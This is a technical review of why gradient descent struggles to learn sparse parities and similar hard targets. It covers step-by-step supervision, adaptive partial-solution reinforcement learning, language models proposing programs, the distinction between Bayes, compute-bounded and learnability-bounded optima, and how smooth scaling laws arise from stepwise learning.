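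The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the trained network gives the correct answer on all 2ⁿ inputs. Each phase takes a number of steps proportional to n and uses a batch of about n³ examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Because the zigzag function is fixed, training only has to find the set. The training procedure in the proof rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, although experiments succeeded without rounding.

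Tsilivis and colleagues also tested an ordinary ReLU network on parities over 12 of 25 bits, with 10 per cent of the final labels wrong. They gave the network the running parities as extra inputs and gradually replaced these with zeros during training. The network learned to predict the parity without them, while direct training failed. A computer could easily try all 5.2 million sets of 12 bits, so at this size the failure of direct training shows only a weakness of gradient descent. The network also learned when all the stages of this replacement were mixed in random order.

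Experiments with standard transformers used the task of adding 15 to 25 numbers modulo a small number, which for modulo 2 is the parity of all the input bits. The models failed to learn this from final answers alone but learned it when the training data included all the intermediate sums. When these sums were gradually removed during training, a four-layer transformer often learned to answer directly, but it was less accurate on inputs whose totals were distributed differently from those in training. Models that continued to write out the sums lost little or no accuracy on such inputs.

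### Rewards and partial solutions

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own outputs, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If only a complete, correct solution earns the full reward, the model may never produce one by chance. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tested this on a task called chain-of-parities. Given L input bits X₁ to X_L, the model has to write Y₁, Z₁, Y₂, Z₂ and so on. It can choose each Yᵢ freely, but each Zᵢ has to satisfy

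Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ

with Z₀ = 0. For L = 16, a random output in the right format is correct with a probability of 1 in 65,536.

The rule for each Zᵢ is a parity over three bits. When the model writes Z₁₆, there are 47 earlier bits in the sequence, which contain 16,215 possible sets of three. By a standard counting argument, 24 examples almost always identify the right set. Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 1,024 complete solutions. It learned the format but not the rule. Standard reinforcement learning then got stuck at 0.1, the reward for a well-formed but incorrect answer.

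Their method, AdaBack, shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. If only the last pair is missing, a random guess is right half the time. AdaBack adjusts how much it reveals of each example based on the model's recent success, showing less as rewards improve so that the model has to write more steps itself. The model learned the whole task this way in fewer than 700 iterations. An earlier method, which used partial solutions of all lengths without adapting to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

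Amani and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing two correct endings of the same partial solution. If the model flips the last Y, it also has to flip the last Z, and nothing else changes. Rewards for both endings therefore show that Z depends on Y, just as a flip in the random walk shows that a bit is relevant. The model then has to find only the other two bits in the rule. SGD usually needs about n^(k−1) examples to find k unknown bits among n visible ones. With 47 visible bits, that is about 2,200 examples for three unknown bits and 47 for two, and the 1,024 training examples fall between these figures. This comparison is only suggestive because the constants are unknown. The evidence is this informal argument and an experiment with one model, and there is no theorem.

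AdaBack still needs labelled steps, because it takes every partial solution from a complete one in the training set. Unlike training on complete solutions alone, it also lets the model try different endings and have them checked.

### Whether the help gives away the answer

For Daniely and Malach's inputs and for running parities, it is largely true that training succeeds only because the trainer supplies the answer. The trainer knows the hidden set and could directly write down the weights of a small network that computes the parity. These results show that ordinary training can use this information, but not how to find an unknown set.

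For other tasks, however, people may be able to write out the steps without knowing which weights would carry them out. Tsilivis and colleagues cite experiments on multiplication by Deng and colleagues (2024), who gradually removed the written steps during training. The resulting models could answer directly, although training them to do so from the start had seemed hopeless.

A trainer could supply labelled examples from biased inputs or random walks without knowing which bits the parity depends on. The trainer would feed suitable inputs to a black box that computes the parity and record its answers. The learner would still receive more information than independent uniform examples provide, because the trainer chose which inputs to label. Sorting a given mixture requires no new labels, since the learner can count the −1s in each input itself.

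Sometimes the structure of the data helps without any trainer. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) study inputs that are many noisy copies of a few hidden bits. For a fixed number N of hidden bits, they prove that gradient descent can learn any function of them, including their parity, from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log n. The proof uses a polynomial nonlinearity of degree at least 2ᴺ, or 1,024 for ten hidden bits. Every input bit carries information about one of the hidden bits, so gradient descent avoids the search through irrelevant bits that makes sparse parity hard to learn.

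Biased inputs and random walks help a learner largely because flipping one of parity's hidden bits always flips the answer. They would not help with a pseudorandom function, which remains secure even when an attacker chooses the inputs. An efficient learner could query the function on biased inputs or random walks of its own and still do no better than guessing.

Labels for intermediate steps could make a pseudorandom function learnable, but only by revealing its secret. In the construction that applies a generator once for each input bit, the first intermediate string for one input is enough to compute the function on every other input with the same first bit. Two such strings, one from an input that starts with 0 and one from an input that starts with 1, are enough to compute the function on all inputs.

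## Short programs that a language model writes and a trained transformer misses

Parity, primality and several other functions that gradient descent struggles to learn can be written in a few lines of code. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, gave pretrained language models labelled examples of such functions and had them write programs that might have produced the labels. Given 200 examples, each 100 bits long, GPT-5 found parities over ten unknown bits. Transformers also trained on 200 examples did no better than guessing.

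### Searching through all programs

This Python expression computes a parity over ten bits in 62 characters:

sum(x[i] for i in [4, 17, 23, 38, 41, 56, 62, 77, 85, 90]) % 2

Suppose a learner knows only that some short program produces the labels. It can try every string of characters in order of length and return the first program that fits all the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of that program on new inputs is at most

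[L·ln A + ln(2L²/δ)]/m

where L is the length of the target program, A is the number of possible characters and m is the number of examples. The bound holds because a program with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and there are at most Aᴸ programs of length L. For L = 62, A = 128 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is about 314, so about 6,300 examples guarantee an error of at most 5 per cent. A learner that knew the target was a parity over ten of 100 bits would need only about 51 examples to identify it with the same 99 per cent confidence.

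Searching every string of 62 characters is infeasible because there are more than 10¹³⁰ of them. SGD avoids this search, but for functions like parity it may need far more examples than the search would.

### A lower bound for rounded gradients

Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples for a restricted form of SGD. Each step changes a single weight, using a batch of fresh examples. Before averaging over the batch, the learner rounds each example's derivative to b bits. If this procedure reaches an error of at most 1/4 on every parity over k of n bits, with probability at least 5/6, the total number of examples must be at least of order

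√N/2ᵇ

where N is the number of sets of k bits.

The proof translates training into statistical queries. Let t = q·2ᵇ, where q is the number of examples used in training. About t queries, each as precise as an average over about t examples, can replace the rounded derivatives. At that precision, distinguishing parity labels from coin flips takes about N/t queries. So t must be at least of order N/t, and therefore at least of order √N.

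For ten bits out of 100, √N is about 4.2 million. With 8 bits of precision, the bound is about 16,000 examples, ignoring constants. With 16 bits it falls to 63, and with 22 bits to less than one. The bound is much stronger for larger sets. For 50 bits out of 100, it is about five billion examples at 16 bits of precision.

This theorem does not explain why the transformers failed in the experiments. Their training updated all the weights together and reused examples, and at 16 bits the theorem's bound for ten hidden bits is below the 200 examples available. The conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that ordinary SGD needs about n^(k−1) examples, here 10¹⁸, fits the failure better.

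### Proposing and checking

Singhal and colleagues call their method LLM-PV, for "propose and verify". It splits the 200 examples into two halves and puts the first half in a prompt. The language model writes up to five Python programs. The method discards duplicates and programs that do not run, tests the rest on the second half and keeps the one with the lowest error. It never updates the language model's weights or shows the model these test results.

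The method works only if at least one of the proposed programs is likely to be good. If each proposal is good with probability p, the probability that none of k proposals is good is (1 − p)ᵏ. With five proposals, p must be at least 0.52 for a 97.5 per cent chance of at least one good program. For random strings of 62 characters, p is close to zero.

Checking a program is much easier. A program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a probability of about 0.00003 of getting all 100 validation labels right, so a perfect score is strong evidence that a program is more accurate than this, even after five attempts. The paper's general guarantee, which also covers imperfect scores, is much looser. With five programs, 100 validation examples and δ = 0.05, it adds 35 percentage points to the error.

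### Thirteen tasks

The main tests used inputs of length 100 and equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In four tasks, the learner had to compute the parity of all the bits, the first 50, three bits chosen at random, or ten bits chosen at random. In others, it had to recognise a fixed pattern anywhere in the input, a palindrome, or correctly nested brackets of two types.

Two tasks involved 100-digit numbers. In the first, the label was whether the number was prime, and every number ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9 so that the last digit was little help in predicting the label. In the second, the label was whether the number plus 47 was prime. Another task was to determine whether a graph had many separate components relative to its number of edges.

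The cellular automaton task replaces each bit xᵢ with xᵢ₋₁ XOR (xᵢ OR xᵢ₊₁), treating positions beyond the ends as 0, and the label is the parity of the new string. Unless the input is all 1s, this equals a simpler quantity, the parity of the number of blocks of consecutive 1s in the input that touch neither end.

The last task used SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. The label was the parity of those bits.

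The baselines included three transformers with one to two billion weights, trained on the examples from random initial weights. Singhal and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained versions of these models, updating either all the layers or only the top two, four or eight. They chose the fine-tuning settings by test accuracy, which favours this baseline. In the other main baseline, in-context learning, a language model is given all 200 examples in its prompt and predicts the label of a new input.

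The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first two result columns show the best of the three transformers on each task. "With code" means that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, could run programs before answering.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | GPT-5 in context, with code | GPT-5 with LLM-PV, no code | GPT-5 with LLM-PV, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52 | 51 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
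| Parity of first 50 bits | 51 | 51 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 54 | 51 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51 | 51 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Contains 00111111 | 52 | 62 | 51 | 78 | 100 |
| Contains 10101010 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 65 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 52 | 50 | 91 | 50 | 100 |
| Nested brackets | 52 | 53 | 59 | 80 | 100 |
| Cellular automaton parity | 50 | 51 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
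| Prime | 59 | 59 | 62 | 53 | 100 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 56 | 60 | 56 | 64 | 81 |
| Graph components | 55 | 66 | 51 | 51 | 97 |
| SHA-256 parity | 51 | 51 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

The in-context tests used only 100 new inputs, so guessing alone would produce scores a few points above or below 50. The other tests used 10,000.

With code, LLM-PV was perfect on ten of the 13 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with code, was perfect on eight, including all four parities, but scored only 53 per cent on the cellular automaton and 81 per cent on nested brackets. The three open models, which could not run code, did much worse. Two found the parity of all the bits, but none found a parity over hidden bits.

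GPT-5 also performed poorly in MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, two existing systems for automated machine learning that let it write, run and revise code. Both systems scored about 50 per cent on ten hidden bits, so access to a strong model and a code interpreter was not enough to do well.

Searching through formulas without a language model was not enough either. Singhal and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that mutated and recombined formulas made of NOT, AND, OR and XOR, and kept those that fitted the examples best. Parity over ten bits can be written as a short formula of this kind, but the algorithm reached only 54 per cent accuracy. A formula that includes only some of the right bits does no better than chance, so selection cannot favour it. On palindromes, where simpler rules are partly right, the same algorithm reached 87 per cent.

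### More examples and longer inputs

Two hundred examples is very few for SGD, which is conjectured to need about 10,000 even for three hidden bits out of 100. The version of the paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning therefore includes a comparison on ten hidden bits, the cellular automaton and primality, with up to 100,000 training examples.

For this comparison, Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, with 75 million weights, for 1,000 passes over the data. With 100,000 examples it reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on the training set for every task and input length. The test accuracy was very different:

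| Task | Length 20 | Length 25 | Length 30 | Length 50 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 54 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Cellular automaton parity | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Prime | 60 | 59 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The transformer learned the cellular automaton at length 20, where the training set covered almost a tenth of all possible inputs. At length 25, the training set covered only 0.3 per cent of them. An exhaustive search for the shortest program that fits 100,000 examples would guarantee at least 98 per cent accuracy on all three tasks, but running it is infeasible.

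LLM-PV scored 100 per cent on both the parity of ten hidden bits and primality when given 100 examples, but about 50 per cent when given ten. It could not have identified the parity from ten examples, because ten labels can distinguish at most 1,024 hidden sets of bits.

These results are more limited for parities over three hidden bits, which the larger comparison left out. The new experiments show only that training fails to learn them from 200 examples. Barak and colleagues' networks did learn such parities, on shorter inputs and with fresh examples.

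Singhal and colleagues also tested whether predictors learned from short inputs work on longer ones, training on 200 examples of length 10 and testing on lengths up to 100. Transformers trained by SGD did well at length 10, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent as the inputs grew. For three hidden bits and for pattern matching, LLM-PV found programs that work at any length. For example, a program that reads three fixed positions is unaffected by extra bits after them.

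When Singhal and colleagues ran LLM-PV separately at each length, it sometimes did better on longer inputs. On nested brackets, accuracy was 77 per cent at length 20, 80 per cent at length 60 and 100 per cent at length 100. With only five proposals, LLM-PV can find a good program at one length but not at another.

### Recalling a rule and finding one

The most serious objection to these results is that the language model may only need to match the examples to a rule in its training data, which surely included programs for parity, palindromes and primality.

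Singhal and colleagues show GPT-5's reasoning on the primality task, where it was given 100 examples of 100-digit numbers. It first tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then rules based on remainders, and finally wrote the Miller–Rabin test, a standard fast method for recognising primes. GPT-5 had to recognise the rule, but it did not have to invent the test. The examples also offered hints, since simple divisibility checks do better than chance on balanced data of this kind. Checking only for divisibility by 3 is right about 67 per cent of the time, and checking all primes below 100 is right about 85 per cent of the time.

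Adding 47 before testing for primality makes the rule less familiar. The score drops from 100 per cent to 81 per cent, which suggests that familiarity matters. Singhal and colleagues take the 81 per cent as evidence that the model does more than remember patterns in primes. But the exact rule would still score 100 per cent, and the lower score could come from a program with a few divisibility tests or from an average of successful and failed runs.

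The model cannot have solved the parities over hidden bits by recall, because the positions were drawn at random for each run. A blind guess at ten positions out of 100 has a 1 in 1.7 × 10¹³ chance of being right, and LLM-PV made at most five attempts. The validation step could not have found the positions either, because five validation scores amount to five statistical queries, which provide almost no information about a hidden parity. The model must have worked out the positions from the individual examples in its prompt before it proposed a program.

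Running code seems to have been essential for this, since accuracy without it was about 50 per cent. With code, GPT-5 could test all 161,700 sets of three bits in moments. For ten bits, it could solve the linear equations given by the 100 examples in the prompt. On average only one wrong set of any size also satisfies all of them, and the chance that some wrong set of ten bits does is about 10⁻¹⁷. The model therefore probably recalled the idea of parity and a method for solving equations, then used them to find a set it had never seen. In that case, it did much of the search within a single proposal, rather than only supplying likely programs for others to check.

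The failure on SHA-256 shows that knowing a rule is not enough either. Python's standard library includes SHA-256, so a program of one or two lines can compute the label, and one correct guess would have matched every validation example. But the examples give no clue that the function is SHA-256, and programs that are almost right score no better than random ones. If the labels instead depended on a secret random key, as in a pseudorandom function, no efficient method could succeed, including one that uses a language model.

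These results are consistent with the lower bounds for statistical queries, because the model reads individual examples, as Gaussian elimination does. Gradient descent also produced GPT-5's weights, but from other data. A model trained this way can find a function by proposing and checking programs, even when gradient descent fails to find that function by training a network directly on the same examples. Abbe and Sandon had to build Gaussian elimination into a network's initial weights, whereas GPT-5 learned its methods through general training.

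The advantage depends on the data following a short, exact rule. Singhal and colleagues also tried LLM-PV on five ordinary datasets, including ones for predicting income and diabetes. It beat the best standard method only on a dataset about mushrooms, by 1.4 percentage points, and was within two points of it on the other four.

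## Which optimum training approaches as it scales

On ordinary datasets, programs written by a language model did about as well as standard methods. Those datasets may contain no short rule that training misses, or may contain short rules that neither approach finds. Similarly, loss falls towards some limit as training runs get larger, but that limit could be the Bayes optimum, the compute-bounded optimum or the learnability-bounded optimum.

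### Defining the three optima

Let L_f(h) be the expected loss of a predictor h on new inputs when f determines the labels, apart from any random errors in them. The first two optima are

B(f) = the lowest L_f(h) of any function h

C_s(f) = the lowest L_f(h) of any network h with at most s weights

B(f) is the Bayes optimum and C_s(f) is the compute-bounded optimum. The learnability-bounded optimum also depends on a distribution P of targets and a list of permitted training methods, each with limits on its data and time. Someone chooses a method A from the list before drawing a target f from P. The method trains on examples of f and returns a network A(f) with at most s weights. The optimum is then

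M(P) = the lowest average of L_f(A(f)) that any permitted method A achieves

where the average is over the targets, the examples and the method's own random choices.

For any target, C_s(f) is at least B(f), because networks with at most s weights compute only some of the possible functions. The trained network A(f) is one of these networks, so its loss is at least C_s(f). Averaged over P, the three optima are therefore in increasing order. This requires the trained network and the best network to have the same size limit, since a trained network with 10,000 units can easily have a lower loss than the best network with five.

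For example, suppose each input has 100 random bits and two more bits that place it in one of four equally common groups. The loss is measured in bits, so guessing gives a loss of 1. The networks have at most a million weights, and gradient descent runs for a feasible number of steps with an error of 0.001 in each gradient component.

| How the group gets its labels | Best predictor | Best network | Best result of gradient descent |
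|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first bit | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Parity over a random hidden set | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Fixed table of 2¹⁰⁰ random bits | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| New coin flip for each example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | about 0.5 | about 0.75 |

If the permitted methods also include Gaussian elimination, the last average falls to about 0.5. The learnability-bounded optimum is therefore meaningless without a stated list of permitted methods.

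The distribution of targets matters for a similar reason. If P contains only one target, a method can ignore the examples and return the best network for that target, which makes M(P) equal to C_s(f). Drawing the target after choosing the method prevents this, and so can limiting the choice to a short list of methods. If the list contains only gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights, the optimal loss for the parity of all the bits is close to that of guessing, even though this parity is a single fixed function. Adding gradient descent from initial weights of ±1 to the list brings the optimal loss close to zero.

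Goel and colleagues make the same distinction between the best classifier, the best network of polynomial size and the best efficient learner.

### What counts as compute

The definition of C_s(f) limits only the size of the network, and so the compute needed to run it, not the compute needed to find its weights. But in work on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and training, "compute" usually means training compute.

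If the limit covers both training and running, the optimum becomes the lowest average loss that any method can reach within a total budget. Like M(P), it needs a distribution of targets, because otherwise the method could contain the answer from the start. The two readings give different results for the targets in earlier sections:

| Target on 1,000 bits | Limit on running only | Limit on training and running | Gradient descent |
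|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parity, correct labels | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| Hidden parity, a quarter of labels wrong | 0.81 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Pseudorandom function with a random key | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |

The middle column assumes a feasible compute budget and the usual cryptographic assumptions. For the pseudorandom function, the gap between the best network and the trained one disappears when the budget has to cover training, because no method could find the key within it. For parity with correct labels, the gap remains, because Gaussian elimination can find the set of relevant bits with little computation, while gradient descent fails to find it within the same budget.

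Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's 1995 notion of bounded optimality is close to the first reading. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program for that machine has a higher expected score in those environments. The definition ignores how anyone would find the program. If an agent's only task is to compute one particular parity, a program that contains the hidden set is bounded optimal even if no feasible search could have found it.

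If the environment instead draws a new hidden set for every run, the program has to learn the set during the run. The machine's limits then apply to learning as well, and a bounded-optimal program would need a method such as Gaussian elimination. But the definition of bounded optimality still leaves out how hard it is to find that program.

### When more scale closes the gap

For fixed k and n, learning a parity over k of n bits takes a finite amount of training, so enough scale does close the gap. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about n^(k−1) examples. If so, with 100 input bits, each additional bit in the parity multiplies the number of examples needed by 100. Ignoring constants, 10¹³ examples would be enough for parities over seven bits, and 10¹⁶ would be enough for nine.

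If k stays fixed while n grows, the training required grows only as a fixed power of n. When k is ten, doubling the input length multiplies the number of examples needed by 512. But if the hidden set contains half of the bits, the number of possible sets grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, and ten more input bits make the search about a thousand times larger. An amount of training that grows as a fixed power of n then falls increasingly short of what is needed.

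Whether scale closes the gap therefore depends on whether the problem grows too. With a large enough budget, training on a fixed problem eventually succeeds, although a 128-bit key may take 10³⁸ attempts. If people use larger models to attempt longer problems, the gap can stay near one bit per label at every scale.

Scale can also change how a model finds the function. GPT-5, which came from a large general training run, found hidden parities by writing programs, but training a network directly on the same examples cannot find them.

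### A smooth average of sudden steps

In measured scaling laws, the loss usually falls smoothly as a power of the model's size or the amount of data. But a smooth average can combine many separate thresholds, so this doesn't show that every part of the problem can be learned.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of 500 parity tasks. Each task is to compute the parity of its own set of three bits out of 100, and 500 control bits indicate which task applies. The frequency of the kth most common task is proportional to k^(−1.4), so the most common task makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

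Their theory assumes that a network has either learned a task or is guessing. If the frequencies are proportional to k^(−(α+1)) and the network has learned the n most common tasks, the remaining loss is the total frequency of all the others. For a long list of tasks, this is roughly proportional to

n^(−α)

In the experiment, α is 0.4. Learning the ten most common tasks lowers the average loss from 1 bit to about 0.27, and learning the 100 most common lowers it to about 0.06. The 100th task contributes about 0.0005 bits, so even a sudden drop in its loss is invisible in the average.

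Power laws for size and data follow from two further assumptions. If each task uses a fixed number of weights, n is proportional to the size N of the network, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If learning each task requires a fixed number of examples of that task, learning the nth task requires a training set whose size is proportional to n^(α+1), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)) for D training examples. With α = 0.4, ten times as many weights would divide the loss by about 2.5, and ten times as much data by about 1.9.

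Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU units and compared training sets of 10,000 to five million examples. As the theory predicts, the loss on each task dropped after a plateau, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The average loss fell smoothly, although the results were noisier for network size than for data.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing of these drops in a simpler model. It has every parity built in as a ready-made feature, and training only has to scale each feature by the product of two weights. Let R be this product for a task of frequency p, S its correct value and η the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, then

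dR/dt = 2ηp·R(S − R)

R grows slowly while it is small, then speeds up, and levels off near S. A task that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Nam and colleagues define compute as the number of features times the training time. When compute is split optimally between the two, the loss scales as compute to the power −α/(α+2), and training lasts just long enough to learn the rarest task the model has room for.

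A real network has to find the hidden bits first. Nam and colleagues account for this search with constants fitted to networks trained on a single task, a parity over three of 32 bits. These networks learned about 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made parities. They needed about 800 examples and four hidden units to learn the task. With these constants, the model gave fairly accurate predictions of when networks trained on five tasks would learn each one. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning a task, because their hidden units developed at different speeds.

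In both models, the tasks differ in frequency but not in difficulty, and all of them can be learned by training. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the examples belong to a parity over 50 hidden bits. The average loss would still fall smoothly, but it would level off at about 0.05 bits. Researchers often fit a power law plus a constant to such curves, and they could easily mistake the fitted constant for the Bayes optimum, which is 0 here. The constant estimates the limit for one kind of training, and a good fit does not show whether that limit is the Bayes optimum.

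Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analysed a case in which SGD has to find the features itself. The target is a sum of many hidden units with Gaussian inputs, and each unit has an information exponent above 2, which makes its direction hard to find at first. SGD learns the individual units abruptly and at different times, but the total loss follows a smooth scaling law, so the smoothness does not depend on building the features in.

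### Later tests

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compared two predictions for how the loss on multitask parity falls with the number of training steps. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the network learns tasks in parallel at speeds proportional to their frequencies, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1). The rival "Domino" model predicts an exponent of α, as expected if the network learned the tasks one at a time and each took equally long. The paper reports that the best-performing optimiser settings gave exponents between the two.

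In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks, each over two bits. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. The network usually learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and its learning time.

They then gave each of 32 tasks two parities, one of its own and one shared with other tasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. Predicting from the frequency of each answer alone gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Using the task's own parity lowers the loss to 0.5 bits, because the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 otherwise. On one such task, the loss levelled off near 0.5 bits, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity.

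Minniti and colleagues propose that the time to learn a computation is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. Earlier models hold κ constant. In a staircase function, learning each step lowers κ for the next. A parity over 50 hidden bits has no such steps, and its κ is very large.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticises the quantization model for usually treating skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation and suggested that skills may depend on one another.

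*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real text. They trained language models of 290 million to six billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in more than 110 runs. In the main experiment, they recorded the loss on individual tokens throughout the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss.

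The loss on a typical token stayed flat, fell within a short part of the run, and then levelled off. The same token's loss fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the total loss curve from the times of these drops and one average shape for all of them. They also used the times to give more weight to training text whose tokens the model would learn in the next part of the run. This made the validation loss fall 11 per cent faster.

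Michaud and colleagues had earlier compared Pythia language models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. They suggested that predicting such a token depends on several skills, but acknowledged that learning might just be gradual. The two findings are compatible because the curve that Wang and colleagues fit to each token's loss captures the largest drop and smooths over smaller ones.

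Wang and colleagues also identify a group of tokens that the model does not learn. Some may be unpredictable, some may need a larger network, and some may follow a rule that training cannot find. The total loss has the same three possible explanations, and the curves alone are not enough to tell which apply.

### Whether natural tasks contain hard targets

Many researchers who study network internals see deep learning as a form of program synthesis. In this view, training searches for short programs made of simple, reusable parts, and the search is general enough to find whatever structure the data contain.

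The best evidence comes from networks whose internal computations researchers have examined. A small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 first memorised its examples and only much later learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen. Its weights implement an algorithm that represents numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometric identities. A network that classifies photographs has a unit that detects dog heads by combining the outputs of units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

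The main difficulty for this view is explaining how gradient descent searches for programs. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, and gradient descent only has information about small changes to the current weights. Simple programs may lie on downhill paths to more complex programs that share their parts, which would explain why networks learn staircase functions. This cannot be true of every short program, because the program for a hidden parity is short and no partial version of it lowers the loss.

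The program synthesis view therefore also depends on a claim about the data, that practical tasks rarely contain targets like parity. Furman and colleagues call the worst-case results "clearly unrealistic" given the success of deep learning, but do not identify which property makes practical targets easier to learn.

Several findings support this. Networks trained by gradient descent do well on many kinds of images, text and sound. The tokens that Wang and colleagues tracked became learnable at repeatable times, which would be surprising if learning them required a lucky search. On ordinary datasets, the method that found hidden parities did little or no better than standard methods.

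However, much of this evidence comes from tasks on which training succeeded. A network that never learned a rule has no circuit for it, so taking networks apart reveals little about the rules they missed. People also tend to publish and use models for tasks the models do well.

Natural data may contain hard targets, because people and machines produce some text by computation. Michaud and colleagues point out that predicting text requires the computations behind it, such as the arithmetic needed to complete a sum. Some of those computations resemble parity. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN, for instance, is chosen so that a weighted sum of all the digits is a multiple of 10, with weights that alternate between 1 and 3. If the first twelve digits were random, knowing any eleven of them would leave all ten possible last digits equally likely. Web pages also contain encrypted messages and the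 outputs of cryptographic functions such as SHA-256.

These examples prove that hard targets exist in natural data, but not that they matter much for the average loss. ISBNs and encrypted strings make up a tiny share of ordinary text. Hard targets may matter more for particular abilities, such as the modular addition that transformers failed to learn from final answers alone, although the rule is simple and close to ordinary arithmetic.

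No efficient test of the data can settle the question completely, because if some of the apparent noise in natural data came from a secure pseudorandom function, nobody could tell it from real noise without the key. People know that encrypted text follows a rule only because they know how it was made. On present evidence, hard targets probably account for little of the loss that better training could remove on common tasks, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining loss they cause.

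### Inferring structure from good performance

Selection theorems let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its good performance. The gap between the optima affects only the theorems that assume the agent is optimal.

One simple theorem about parity does not need this assumption. Suppose a predictor ignores one of the hidden bits. Flipping that bit changes the correct label but not the prediction, so the predictor is right on exactly one of any two inputs that differ only in that bit. Its accuracy on uniformly random inputs is therefore 50 per cent, so any predictor with higher accuracy must depend on every hidden bit.

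Someone who measures 90 per cent accuracy on enough new inputs can apply this result without knowing how training found the weights. Accuracy above about 85 per cent also supports a stronger conclusion, because the square of the predictor's Fourier coefficient at the hidden set is then more than half of the total in Parseval's identity. No other set can have a coefficient that large, so the predictor's answers identify the hidden set.

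The measurement has to use the distribution in the theorem. In the biased inputs that Cornacchia and Mossel used for a parity over 20 bits, each bit is +1 with probability 39/40, so a predictor that ignores the input and always answers +1 is right about 68 per cent of the time.

A theorem about the optimum applies to a trained network only if training reached that optimum. For example, the best network with 101 hidden ReLU units computes any parity on 100 bits exactly, so it depends on every bit in the parity's hidden subset. But when that subset has 50 bits, gradient descent typically returns a network that does no better than guessing, and the theorem implies nothing about that network's structure. A large training budget or a smooth loss curve doesn't show that training reached the best network, since the curve may be approaching the learnability-bounded optimum.

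Some theorems require only that the agent be close to optimal. For parity with correct labels, the lowest possible loss is zero, so the measured loss shows how close a network is. Nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on natural text with bounded compute, so even a model with low measured loss may be far from optimal.
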